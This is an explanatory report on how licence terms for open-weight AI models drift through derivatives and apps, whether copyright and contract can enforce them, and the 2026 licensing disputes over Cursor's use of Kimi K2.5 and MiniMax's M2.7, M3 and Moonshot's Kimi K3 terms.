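A licence limits a business only if the business follows it or a court would enforce it. Three large audits in 2025 and 2026 compared the licences of AI models with those of the models and apps that people made from them, and found that the later licences often omit the original restrictions. It is unclear what a developer could do about this, mainly because copyright may not protect a model's weights.

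### Terms lost between models and apps

Licence drift is the loss or loosening of licence terms as people copy a model, modify it and build it into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from training data through models to finished software. In April 2025 they collected the details of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for Python files that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and checked that the code loaded the model. They found about 7,000 of these models in use across some 136,000 software projects.

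A program checked whether the licences in each pair of model and project were compatible, and found conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 pairs (35.5%). Most of the conflicts (84.9%) were between a model under a licence written for AI, which usually restricts use, and a project under a permissive licence. Permissively licensed projects that used models licensed only for non-commercial use accounted for about 12,600 conflicts, a tenth of all conflicts and 3.5% of all pairs.

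The projects behind the 35.5% figure contain code that calls a model by name, which normally downloads the weights from Hugging Face. An MIT licence on the project may therefore cover only the programmer's own work, which the programmer is free to license. Jewitt and colleagues counted these cases as conflicts because AI licences commonly require apps to pass on the original terms. Under two existing sets of compatibility rules, which take less account of AI licences, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the pairs conflict.

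Programmers also seem to choose permissive licences out of habit. About 91% of the licences in these projects were permissive, whatever the model's terms. Among projects that used closed models over the internet, where the programmer never receives any weights, 81.5% also had permissive licences.

The audit found that only 6.7% of the links from non-commercial models led to a project with a non-commercial licence, so app developers rarely repeat a model's terms. This does not show that they broke those terms. For example, a student who loads a non-commercial model for coursework and publishes the code under MIT has not used the model commercially. The risk falls on someone who later copies the project into a product and assumes that the MIT licence covers the model too.

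### From one model to the next

A wrong licence is more serious when people fine-tune a model and upload the result, because they pass on the weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each derivative to its parent through the "base model" its uploader named. They could compare licences for 320,065 links, and in 14.98% of these, or about 48,000, the derivative had a different licence from its parent.

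Most derivatives therefore kept the parent's licence. Where the licence changed, it tended to become looser. Where derivatives replaced Google's old Gemma terms, they most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, although anyone who passed on the model had to include the Gemma terms. Changes from the Creative Commons non-commercial licence to MIT outnumbered changes the other way, and some derivatives moved from that licence to Creative Commons licences without the non-commercial term. These results show the usual direction of change, not how often a non-commercial model ends up under MIT.

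A few licence changes probably made the terms stricter. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order models tend to move through them, and one non-commercial Creative Commons licence came after both MIT and Apache 2.0. Someone who fine-tunes a permissively licensed model may legitimately add stricter terms, because permissive licences let people put their own terms on a new version.

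Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, but carelessness would produce much the same pattern. About 30% of the derivatives' descriptions contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", so software may have filled in some of the licence labels without the uploader considering them. A mismatch can also be harmless, as with the copies of Phi-2 that still carry the old research licence.

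### Permissive labels without a licence

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked the files of 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence, all of which are permissive, for the full licence text and a copyright notice. The text was missing from 95.8% of the models. Only 132 models, or 3.2%, had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2% of the apps that used them. Large organisations did no better, with both present in seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face.

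The missing text matters because permissive licences require anyone who passes on a copy to include it, which they cannot do if they never received it. Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, argue that reuse may then fall outside the licence, leaving the model under ordinary copyright, where only the owner may copy it.

This is probably too pessimistic for most users. An owner who labels its own model "Apache 2.0" has told the public that they may use it, and would have a weak case against anyone who relied on the label. The duty to include the licence text also applies only to people who pass on copies, so it would not affect a developer who runs the model on their own machines as part of a writing app. The missing text is more worrying when the uploader is not the owner, because users then have only the uploader's word for the terms.

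Apps seldom kept the licence and notice, even where a model's owner supplied both. Apps kept the notice in only 121 of the 2,104 links between such models and apps. Jewitt and colleagues could audit only models whose training data they could trace, and only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare any training data, so the results may not hold for the rest.

All three audits measure the licence terms shown on public websites. They do not measure how many sales developers lost, or how many products companies abandoned after their lawyers found a non-commercial term. They also miss private use, such as a bank running a model licensed only for non-commercial use on its own servers, which leaves no trace on GitHub or Hugging Face.

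### One mislabelled model, step by step

Suppose a volunteer takes Command R, which Cohere released for non-commercial use, fine-tunes it on legal letters, and uploads the result with an MIT label. The developer of the writing app sees that MIT allows commercial use and builds the model into the $10-a-month app.

If copyright protects the weights, the app's developer has no right to charge for the app. Cohere's Creative Commons licence did not let the volunteer grant rights on Cohere's behalf. Everyone who receives the material automatically gets an offer from Cohere on the original terms. The volunteer could therefore apply the MIT licence only to their own contribution, the changes made by fine-tuning. Cohere's licence still covers the rest of the model and permits only non-commercial use, and the fine-tuned model cannot work without that part.

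The developer relied on the label in good faith, but in the United States an honest mistake does not excuse copyright infringement. It can reduce the damages. The developer would find it difficult to recover the money from the volunteer, because the MIT licence excludes liability. Changing the app's own licence would not help either, because a paid product would still breach the model's non-commercial term, although Jewitt and colleagues calculated in their 2025 audit that developers could remove 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects this way. The developer would have to buy a licence from Cohere, replace the model or stop charging.

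Cohere might never find out about a breach, because subscribers would see only their corrected drafts, and nothing in the text would necessarily identify the model. McDuff and colleagues, who studied licences with use restrictions, call tools for tracking whether people follow them "severely lacking". A program that scans code can detect which model an app uses, but is much less able to detect what the app uses it for. The researchers suggest that watermarks in a model's output might eventually help, and note that small developers have few resources to look for breaches.

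### Limits too high to notice

The same mistake would matter much less with a Llama model. The writing app would lack Meta's notices and perhaps the required name, but its 500 subscribers would be far below the 700 million-user threshold.

Many hobbyists seem to see commercial limits this way. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely read the most-discussed posts on selected topics. Their findings on openness and adoption come from 55 posts and the comments on them.

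Some members insisted on a strict definition of open source. Others cared mainly about what they could do with the weights, and pointed out that the commercial limits far exceed what an individual, or even a typical business, would probably earn from a model. One member thought that critics of Meta should be "a bit more grateful" for free models. Some members sold fine-tuned models or installations to businesses, so these opinions came partly from people with a commercial interest.

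The members were right that they would not reach a threshold of 700 million users, and probably right about $1 million in revenue. A non-commercial clause, however, applies from the first payment. The study does not measure how many members held each view, and heavily discussed posts tend to attract people with strong opinions. It still gives a plausible reason why licence drift causes so little alarm, since people who never expect to reach a limit have little reason to check whether the latest upload still includes it.

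### Does copyright protect weights?

The writing app's developer would be in a much better position if copyright did not protect weights, because copying them would not require Cohere's permission.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a Princeton professor of computer science and public policy, and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, say they think American copyright law probably does not protect weights. Their main argument is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register a picture that an AI system made from a written request, because the person who asks for the picture does not control how it is drawn. Henderson and Lemley compare this with training, in which researchers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

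They also argue that weights are functional, in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. American copyright does not cover a process or a method of operation.

A developer could reply that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a file of numbers that nobody can easily read. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a US appeals court held that copying such code was infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software is a translation of code a programmer wrote, whereas a model's weights are not a translation of any human-written text.

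A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of the training data, because copyright can protect an original selection of material that the compiler does not own. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically filtering the public web is creative enough to qualify. The claim would also be awkward for AI companies, because it would help the authors and artists who are suing them on the theory that models contain copies of their work.

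Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, because people wrote it. This gives the developer little control, since users can run most open-weight models with other software.

No court has settled the question. Chae and colleagues also think protection is unlikely, while Stinckwich and colleagues report no agreement on whether standard open source licences can govern weights at all. Henderson and Lemley's argument is most convincing for a large model trained on much of the web. It is less convincing for a small fine-tuned model whose maker wrote or chose every example by hand to produce a particular style, because a court might find enough human choice there. Henderson and Lemley mainly analyse American law, though they cite scholars with similar doubts about Canada and the European Union.

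### What a contract can do

Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract, which, unlike copyright, binds only the people who accepted it. American courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. Meta and Stability AI go further and ask people to accept the terms before downloading models from their official pages.

A volunteer who accepted terms of this kind might be bound by them, but the writing app's developer, who downloaded the volunteer's copy under an MIT label, never agreed to anything with Cohere. Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, so each such upload adds users who never accepted the original contract.

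| Claim | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere against the volunteer | Copyright, and perhaps contract, for replacing the licence | Contract only, if the volunteer accepted the terms |
| Cohere against the app's developer | Copyright, despite the MIT label | Probably none |
| The app's developer against the volunteer | Little, because MIT excludes liability | Probably no loss to recover |

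Even the contract with the volunteer might be unenforceable, because contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. If Congress left something free to copy, a company should not be able to forbid copying it through a standard form contract. Courts therefore ask whether a contract claim involves something that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

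ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) is the main authority in favour of developers, and its facts are close to those of a dispute over a non-commercial model licence. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings to consumers at a low price, for non-commercial use only, and to businesses at a higher price. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it.

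Many American courts have followed ProCD, but Henderson and Lemley report that others have recently become more willing to reject such claims, including the Second and Sixth Circuit appeals courts and perhaps the Ninth. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many AI companies are based. A developer could therefore win or lose on the same licence depending on where it sued.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be the licence terms that courts are least likely to enforce. Judges can refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner uses to stop people from competing, and competition law may also count against such bans. The ban on using Llama 2's output to improve other language models is vulnerable to both objections. An ordinary non-commercial clause is less vulnerable because it applies to all businesses, not only rival AI companies.

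Jewitt and colleagues, in the 2026 audit, are more confident that licences bind people who pass on models. They treat a model as a software component and cite Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), in which a US appeals court held that an owner could enforce the conditions of an open source licence through copyright. They also cite a French appeals court, which in 2024 awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching the GPL, an open source licence. These cases show that courts will enforce a free public licence when the copyright is sound, but they concerned code written by programmers, so they do not address the argument that weights have no human author.

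In a suit by open source programmers over AI code generators, the court dismissed their claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act but let their claim for breach of open source licences continue, according to the National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. The ruling did not decide whether the licences were breached, and it again concerned code.

A licence can also influence what firms do without being enforceable. A start-up seeking investment or a large customer must usually disclose the licences its product depends on, and saying that a term may be void is unlikely to reassure an investor or customer. Few small firms could afford to test the term in court. Non-commercial terms are therefore likely to restrain firms with lawyers and investors far more than anonymous users.

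Lawmakers have begun to rely on licences as well. California's AI Transparency Act requires the companies it covers to include a licence term obliging licensees to keep the feature that marks AI-generated content. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. With an open-weight model, the licensee would still have the files. Licence restrictions provide "no physical barrier to misuse" once the public can download a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Henderson and Lemley have mixed feelings about this weakness because it undermines terms against harmful uses as well as terms against competition. They would prefer legislators to prohibit the harmful uses directly.

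### Paid help for non-commercial users

Courts have more experience with non-commercial terms on teaching materials. Great Minds, an American non-profit, publishes a mathematics curriculum under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. The licence defines non-commercial use with the same "primarily intended" wording that some model developers have borrowed. School districts paid FedEx Office shops in Michigan and New York to copy the curriculum for their classes. Great Minds demanded royalties from FedEx and sued in 2016 when FedEx refused.

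In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled for FedEx because it had copied material as the agent of school districts, whose own use was non-commercial. FedEx conceded that its copying was commercial and would have broken the licence if it had been relying on the licence itself. A teacher who copies worksheets for a school does not need a separate licence, and the judges saw no reason to treat a copy shop differently. An owner who wants to stop non-commercial users from hiring help has to say so in the licence.

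Creative Commons had argued for this result in a brief that the court declined to admit, according to its *Recent U.S. Legal Decision Reinforces Strength CC Licenses* (2018). Creative Commons made the same argument when Great Minds sued another copying business, Office Depot, according to Techdirt's *Creative Commons Continues To Try To Help Courts Understand* (2018). The Ninth Circuit ruled for Office Depot in 2019.

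The rulings matter for open-weight models because few people own a machine that can run a large one. A charity that uses Command R to translate leaflets for refugees can probably run the model on a server rented from a for-profit cloud company. The company would be carrying out the charity's instructions, as FedEx carried out the districts'.

A hosting company that installs Command R itself and sells access to anyone is in a weaker position. The Second Circuit noted that FedEx had sold a copying service and not ready-made copies of the curriculum, whereas the hosting company chooses the model, prepares it in advance and sells access to customers who may be businesses. The writing app's developer could not claim to be the subscribers' agent either, because it chose the model and built a product around it.

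Owners can also rule out this kind of help in advance, as Microsoft did by banning hosting in Phi-2's first licence. The Creative Commons licences contain no such term.

The court in the FedEx case did not decide what "non-commercial" means, because Great Minds accepted that the school districts' own use was allowed. The ruling therefore does not show whether a bank may use a non-commercial model to summarise its loan files.

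### No model licence in court

No reported lawsuit appears to depend on the licence of an open-weight model, although English-language sources could have missed a case in a Chinese or European court. Henderson and Lemley knew of none in late 2024, despite obvious test cases such as people using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence forbade. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open-weight models in this way, but the models' developers did not.

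After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub copyright notices asking it to remove unofficial copies, but gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. The episode did not settle whether the claimed copyright exists, because GitHub's response to a notice does not establish that.

The closest pending case may be Fastcase v. Alexi, which concerns a data licence. Fastcase licensed a database of court decisions to Alexi for a stated purpose, then sued in November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used the database to train and run a public legal research service that competed with Fastcase (Proskauer, *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, 2025). Alexi had denied any breach before the suit. A similar dispute could arise if a university team built an experiment on a research-only model and later turned the experiment into a company. But Alexi had agreed to Fastcase's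 terms directly, so the court need not decide whether licence terms bind people who get a copy from someone else and never agreed to the terms.

A model developer has good reasons not to sue. If a court ruled that copyright does not protect weights, the developer's public licence would lose much of its force, and businesses would have less reason to buy a commercial one. An app that earns $60,000 a year could not pay enough to justify that risk. Asking Hugging Face to remove a copy or complaining in public costs much less. The argument over the coding tool Cursor began with a public complaint in early 2026.

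## Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7: disputes over commercial use in early 2026

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the AI code editor Cursor, launched its own model, Composer 2. It did not mention that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot's licence allowed commercial use but asked large companies to display the model's name, so the dispute was about credit. In April another Chinese developer, MiniMax, released M2.7 under a licence that banned commercial use without written permission. M2.7's users raised many of the questions that Phi-2's users had asked in December 2023.

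### How users found Kimi inside Composer 2

Within hours of the launch, a developer who posts on X as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on their computer and read the requests. The model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks well. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot's staff, who examined the model. Both accounts could be true, since Moonshot had good reason to check such a widely read claim.

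Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, soon confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. He said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that Cursor should have named Kimi from the start.

Cursor did name Kimi K2.5 as the base model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It had tested how well candidate models predicted its own code, knew programming and tracked a program's changing state, and had also considered their efficiency. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion at a time, and trained it further, first on code and then on simulated coding sessions.

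VentureBeat suggested two motives for Cursor's silence at launch: investors valued the company at $29.3 billion partly as an AI research company, and some customers would have been uneasy about a Chinese base model. Both are guesses, and neither concerns the licence, which required only a line of text from Cursor.

### What permission Cursor had

Kimi K2.5 carries the MIT licence with one added condition. A commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" once it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot introduced the condition with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and within days Stefano Maffulli raised it on an Open Source Initiative mailing list. *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025) takes its title from an old term for software whose licence requires users to display its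 maker's name.

The condition is much less restrictive than Llama's threshold clause, because a company above Moonshot's limit may keep using the model without asking for permission. The writing app would only have to keep the licence notices.

Cursor was worth $29.3 billion, so it very probably earned more than $20 million a month. Its extra training would not have exempted it, because the condition covers derivative models and has no exception for those trained mostly by someone other than the licensor. If Cursor had only the public licence, it was almost certainly in breach on launch day.

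Moonshot responded on 20 March by congratulating Cursor. It said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The Decoder also reported that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks. Fireworks AI says it ran copies of the model on three or four groups of machines around the world while Cursor trained it, and that it uses the same service to answer requests from Cursor's customers.

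Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had permission through Fireworks. The companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed the duty to display Kimi's name. It may have replaced the public licence for Fireworks' customers, in which case Cursor never had to credit Kimi. Or it may have covered only Fireworks' service and left the display condition in place, in which case Cursor broke the condition and Moonshot chose not to object. VentureBeat thought that Cursor "may not originally have been meeting" the requirement. Moonshot's statement makes a lawsuit very unlikely, but it is consistent with both explanations.

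Some developers nevertheless treated the case as a precedent. One argued, in the Hugging Face discussion of M2.7's licence, that Cursor had to follow Fireworks' terms and not Moonshot's, because Fireworks had a deal with Moonshot. This holds only if the deal let Fireworks pass on broader rights than the public licence gives. A hosting company that relies on the public licence cannot excuse its customers from its conditions, just as a volunteer who puts an MIT label on Command R cannot permit its commercial use. Unlike the copy shop in the FedEx case, which benefited from its customers' non-commercial status, Cursor benefited from its supplier's commercial agreement, and the wording of that agreement determines how far the benefit extends. A business in Cursor's position can ask its host to confirm in writing that the price includes commercial rights to the model.

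Cursor may not need Kimi much longer. It was already training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware by the time *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* appeared, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. In November, Cursor told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). It cited geopolitical risk, not the licence.

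### MiniMax M2.7 and written permission

MiniMax had allowed more commercial use before M2.7. The Hugging Face licence for an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, was close to Llama 2's. It required only companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get a separate licence, and it banned using the model's output to improve other language models. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* preserves an early file from M2.7's repository, which had MIT terms and allowed any commercial product that displayed the name "MiniMax M2.7". The file was called LICENSE-CODE, so it may have covered only the accompanying software.

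MiniMax replaced these drafts shortly before the release. One user found the terms from six hours earlier and called them "so much more reasonable". In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, a poster also noticed the late change and warned others to read the licence very carefully.

The released licence let anyone use, modify and share M2.7 for non-commercial purposes. This was more than Microsoft had first allowed with Phi-2, since a volunteer could fine-tune M2.7 and publish the result for free. A business needed "separate, prior written authorization", which it had to request by email. If MiniMax agreed, the business also had to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on its website, product or documentation.

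MiniMax defined commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which is close to the Creative Commons wording. It gave three examples: selling products or services that rely on the model, using an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) for business, and putting a modified version to any commercial purpose. It introduced these examples with "without limitation", so other uses could count as well.

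### Writing the code of an app for sale

A user on M2.7's Hugging Face page asked whether someone who downloads the model needs permission to use it to write a commercial application. For example, the developer of the writing app might use M2.7 to write the code for the app's menus and payment page, and a different model to correct subscribers' drafts.

Under the licence as released, the developer would probably have needed authorisation, because the definition depends on the purpose of the use and the developer is running M2.7 to finish a paid product. The three examples suggest a narrower meaning, but they are given "without limitation", so they cannot easily narrow the definition. They mostly describe businesses that use the model itself to serve customers, whereas the finished app would neither contain M2.7 nor need it to run.

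Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, then said that using a self-hosted copy for coding was "absolutely allowed and free". MiniMax added a fifth clause to the licence to reflect this, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*. The later text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, expressly permits three things free of charge:

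- personal use, "including self-hosted deployment for coding, development of applications", agents, tools and research
- non-commercial research or teaching by non-profits, academic institutions and researchers
- changes to the model made solely for those purposes

The new clause helps the app's developer but does not settle the matter. It lists coding and application development as personal use and does not require the application to be free, and MiniMax added it after users had asked this question. However, the list ends with "or other personal purposes", which implies that the coding must itself be personal, and the licence still bans unauthorised commercial use. A developer working alone would have the better argument, because a specific permission usually prevails over a general ban and MiniMax would struggle to disown what Lee had said in public.

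An employee could not rely on the clause as confidently. The web developer who asked in 2024 about using Codestral for a company's website would have been working for an employer, which is hard to describe as personal use. Because the clause specifies "self-hosted" use, a developer who uses M2.7 through a hosting company depends on that company's agreement with MiniMax. Ollama, which makes software for running models and also sells hosted access, obtained a commercial licence before it offered M2.7 in its cloud.

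The added clause did not cover the app's other sources of income. Correcting subscribers' drafts with M2.7, selling access to it, or selling a version fine-tuned on legal letters would still have needed authorisation. Using M2.7 to answer the app's support emails would probably have needed it too, because the definition covers commercial advantage and the second example mentions business "operations".

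Some users feared that the licence also covered everything the model wrote. One gave the example of using M2.7 to fix a Linux graphics driver in order to play a game. Because Google and Amazon run Linux on their servers, this user argued, Linux would then contain "illegal code". Another user agreed that this followed from the licence's text.

The restriction probably does not cover the patch. It applies to the model and its derivative works and, unlike Mistral AI's research licence, does not mention output. Code that a model writes is not normally a modified copy of the model. Someone who fixes a driver to play a game is also not mainly after money, and Google's later use of the patch is separate. The fear was still understandable because the licence left its central term so open to interpretation. A programmer who contributes to projects used by thousands of companies would rather choose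 another model than argue about what the licence means.

### MiniMax's reasons and the users' replies

Lee gave one reason on X, which users then discussed on Hugging Face. Services kept running MiniMax's models badly. Some hosts compressed the weights too heavily, some fed conversations to the model in the wrong format, and some quietly ran a different model. People who tried these services concluded that MiniMax's models were mediocre, and hosts that did the work properly got no credit. A licence that requires every host to ask permission would let MiniMax choose the good ones.

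The other reason, Lee wrote, was that some people at MiniMax had not wanted to release the weights at all, and the licence was "the best outcome I could get". Lee also warned that a backlash would make it harder to argue for the next release. Lee conceded that MiniMax should not have described the terms as a "modified MIT license", and dropped the label.

Old Zhang's AI Learning adds a commercial explanation. Large Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, were selling cheap coding subscriptions that ran other developers' open-weight models, which took customers from the developers' own services. Lee did not mention this directly, but did speak of balancing openness with "business sustainability". A ban on unauthorised hosting addresses both the sales MiniMax loses to cheap copies and the harm that poorly run copies do to its reputation.

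A user called JoeSmith245 proposed a narrower remedy for the first problem. MiniMax could let anyone host the model but reserve its name for services that met a published standard, for example light compression, support for the model's maximum input length, and a minimum speed. A host that fell short could still sell the service under another name. Another user agreed, arguing that this would also prevent confusion among customers about what they were buying.

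The proposal fits Lee's complaint well, since the harm came from bad copies that carried MiniMax's name. It would not have affected the writing app's developer or any other business that used the model out of public view. MiniMax had already done part of this in an earlier model licence, which withheld permission to use its trademarks, as ScanCode LicenseDB records. M2.7's licence did nearly the opposite by requiring authorised businesses to display the name.

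Trademark law in many countries lets a seller name a product truthfully, though, so a host that really ran M2.7 might be free to say so even if it ran the model slowly. MiniMax would have had to test services one by one and show that customers were being misled. The trademark proposal was a good answer to the reason Lee stressed, but it would not have made up for sales lost to cloud companies that ran the model well.

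JoeSmith245 also suggested charging only for live commercial services above a certain size, such as 50 employees or a million tokens an hour, arguing that smaller users were not worth pursuing. Other users objected to Lee's assurances more than to the restriction. Lee had described personal use as free with "no strings attached", but the licence prohibited everybody from using the model for five listed purposes, including any military one. Several users said they needed clear terms rather than promises from an employee who might lack the authority to make them. One liked MiniMax's models but was considering others "just to be sure", because a use that might earn one cent could break the licence.

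In a second discussion on MiniMax's Hugging Face page, the opening post called the company liars for using the term "open source". One user replied in MiniMax's defence that people were receiving a multi-million dollar model for free research and "complaining about the packaging". This is a fair point, since MiniMax had no obligation to release its weights. But the opening post objected only to calling the model open source, not to closed models, and the objection was correct under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Another user predicted that MiniMax would change course once poor adoption hurt it, as the user believed Google had done with Gemma.

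### The looser M3 licence

MiniMax changed its licence terms with its next large model, M3. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) reports that M3 came out two months after M2.7, under what MiniMax calls a community licence. A business that uses M3 in its products must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax once by email. It needs written authorisation only if those products earn more than $20 million a year. The full licence is on Hugging Face.

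Huxiu points out that M3's limit counts only revenue from products that use the model, while the limit for Moonshot's later Kimi K3 counts a whole group's revenue. If the writing app's developer also owned a printing firm with sales of $25 million, it could still use M3 in the app after sending one email, but it would lose its licence under Stability AI's terms.

| What the writing app's developer does | M2.7 at release | M2.7 with the list of free uses | M3 |
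|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects subscribers' drafts with the model | Needs authorisation | Needs authorisation | Credit and one notice |
| Sells a version fine-tuned on legal letters | Needs authorisation | Needs authorisation | Credit and one notice |
| Answers support emails with the model | Probably needs authorisation | Probably needs authorisation | Probably credit and one notice |
| Writes the app's code with the model | Needs authorisation, read literally | Probably free if working alone | Credit and one notice, read literally |

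M3's licence drops the list of free uses and keeps the old definition of commercial use almost word for word, so it is no clearer about whether using the model to write an app's code counts. One user noted on M3's Hugging Face page that the definition and the examples still conflicted. The uncertainty now matters much less, because a developer who is unsure can send the email and add a line to the app's "about" page to be safe.

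A more serious drafting fault is that the opening sentence still grants permission "for non-commercial purposes" only, while the later clause sets conditions for commercial use without expressly permitting it. A court would very likely infer the permission, because a rule about crediting MiniMax in commercial products makes no sense if nobody may sell one. But a reader who stops at the first sentence will wrongly conclude that commercial use is banned. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* page, for example, describes the model as "ready for non-commercial use".

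A bank that summarises its loan files with M3 should still ask MiniMax for permission. If lending counts as a service that uses the model, the bank's revenue from it is almost certainly over the limit. If the summaries are internal and not part of any product or service, the clause on commercial use does not cover them, and the bank has permission only for non-commercial purposes.

Most users were pleased and thanked Lee and the company's lawyers for listening. One M2.7 user asked Lee to apply the M3 terms to that model so that they could use it at work. MiniMax kept the $20 million figure for a later model, MiniMax Music 3, but applied it to a company's total yearly revenue. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* explains that larger companies can buy a licence through Comfy, which has no public price list.

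### How Microsoft and MiniMax responded

Microsoft and MiniMax each released a capable model that businesses could not use, and both received complaints almost immediately. Microsoft did not respond until it had moved Phi-2 to the MIT licence, and it never gave its reasons. MiniMax's representative replied in the thread, explained the company's reasoning and asked which clauses were blocking legitimate uses. MiniMax then clarified M2.7's licence for individuals, but made its main concession only with the next model.

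Lee's openness helped people who wanted to write code with M2.7. They got a public statement and then a licence clause, while llmware never got an answer from Microsoft about its versions of Phi-2. Businesses that had already built on the weights did better with Microsoft, because the Phi-2 model they had downloaded became free to use in a product. A business that had tested M2.7 for a product had to obtain authorisation or move to M3 and repeat its tests and any fine-tuning.

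Microsoft did not depend on income from Phi-2, but MiniMax sells access to its own models, so every business that runs M2.7 on another company's service is a customer it might have had. This makes its caution reasonable, but does not explain why the ban had to cover a writing app with 500 subscribers. MiniMax evidently came to agree, since M3's terms allow small products and require negotiation only for large ones.

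## Licences aimed at hosting companies, July to December 2026

MiniMax's M3 licence requires any business with a large enough product to ask for permission. Moonshot's July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 is narrower. It lets most companies use the model commercially without asking, but a hosting company with revenue above a fairly low limit must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Z.ai, released models with similar clauses in August, and Meta did much the same with Muse Spark Open in October.

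### Why developers turned to hosting companies

Mistral AI had defended its restrictive 2024 licence partly by arguing that other companies profited from its free models without helping to pay for its research. Chinese developers had the same problem. According to the newsletter Interconnected, they had earned money from their open-weight models only by selling access directly. These sales had limited reach, and other companies collected revenue that the developers might have earned.

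Selling access to models became a much bigger business during 2026. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task, sent 79% of the tokens by November, up from 19% a year earlier. An agent may reread its work dozens of times, and the host usually charges for each pass. The token totals include closed models, so they do not show how much hosts earn from open-weight ones. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls the available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

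Moonshot also needed other companies to run its model. Its first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that Moonshot published the weights of later ones. When K3 went on sale on Moonshot's own platform on 16 July, the rush of customers forced the company to pause new sign-ups. It published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, almost 300 times as much as Phi-2. Few customers can run a model that large, so most have to buy access from a company that can, and Moonshot did not have enough machines to serve them all. Charging hosts would let Moonshot earn something from the customers it could not serve itself.

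### Kimi K3's terms

Moonshot AI's licence for *Kimi-K3* grants the same broad permission as the MIT licence, then adds conditions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that Moonshot no longer calls its terms a modified MIT licence, and that it describes K3 as open weight, never as open source. NVIDIA, which offers K3 as a trial service, still lists a "Modified MIT License" on its page. A hosting company that relied on that label could miss the new condition.

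A company must sign an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose" if it or any affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and the whole group's revenue has passed $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Moonshot defines this business as giving others access to a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes finished products that use a model only inside particular features. It also excludes services that only pass requests to models running elsewhere, so OpenRouter does not need an agreement for its marketplace.

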